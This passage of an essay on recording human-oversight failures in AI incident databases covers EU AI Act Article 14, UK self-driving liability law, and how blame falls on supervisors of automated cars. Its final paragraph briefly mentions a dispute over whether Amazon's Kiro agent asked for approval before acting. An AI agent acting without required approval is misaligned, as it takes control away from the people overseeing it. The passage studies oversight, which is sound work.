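The entry for attention is weak, because a supervisor can know that people over-rely on machines and still not watch one closely. The Swedish drivers who hit obstacles had all been instructed on the car's limits. It is also surprising that time is not specifically mentioned, although oversight could hardly be "effective" if the supervisor always learned of a fault too late.

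Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider, which supplies the system, must either build in oversight measures or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. If an incident code recorded who set each condition, a regulator could connect a failure to the company that had that duty. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

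Regulators will still have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that clear standards for judging this are an unsolved problem, as are standards for judging whether supervisors understand a system well enough or recognise their own automation bias. Coded incidents could help regulators decide. If supervisors of one product repeatedly had too little time, its provider would find it hard to argue that they could oversee it effectively. But Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has occurred and does not include near misses. Regulators would therefore see the faults that supervisors missed but few of those they caught.

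### Blame

There is little sign that the code would shift blame from supervisors to companies. The NTSB criticised Uber at length after a detailed public investigation, but prosecutors still charged only Vasquez. A database entry is unlikely to have more effect. In Beckers and colleagues' experiment, people blamed drivers heavily even when they recognised that those drivers could do little to avoid the crash.

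Legislatures can move liability directly. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person in a self-driving vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, subject to exceptions in section 48. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity that is responsible for how it drives. Vehicles that can travel without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee them.

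This protection would not have helped any of the drivers in the six cases, because Level 2 Teslas and Fords always need a human driver in charge and Vasquez's job was to monitor a prototype. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes how the government wants to distinguish such driver assistance from vehicles that need no human monitoring. Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027. They address a cause of failed supervision, drivers' mistaken beliefs about their cars, and do not depend on an investigator coding a crash.

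Most of the new regime is still to come. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. The government's 2026 consultation on safety principles, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves it to other parts of the rules to deal with one of the hardest moments, when the vehicle hands control back to the user-in-charge.

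An oversight code could be useful at that moment, even though it cannot decide who is liable. Suppose a car asks its user to take over and crashes three seconds later. The law will determine who was responsible for the driving at each point. Engineers will want to know whether the user heard the request, how long it took to understand the situation, and whether other users manage it in three seconds. An editor would answer these questions under perception and time, and the answers do not depend on who is liable.

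An oversight-failure code need not excuse reckless supervisors, as long as editors can record more than one label. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver had drunk heavily and was going far over the speed limit, and an editor would record both as known human error. The editor would also record that Ford's system let drivers set a speed above the limit. With both entries on record, the state can still prosecute the driver, and Ford can still change the speed setting. If a database made editors choose a single label, "oversight failure" could replace "drunk driving" in the totals.

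Companies can also fairly complain that an entry naming a manufacturer can read like an accusation, even when an editor has only two newspaper articles to go on. Marking the entry "potential" helps if people who quote it keep the word. A database could reduce the risk by showing the mark and the sentence of evidence wherever the label appears, and by letting the company submit a correction. Amazon's dispute over Kiro would be a good candidate for a correction, because a log showing whether the agent asked for approval could change "unknown" to "known".
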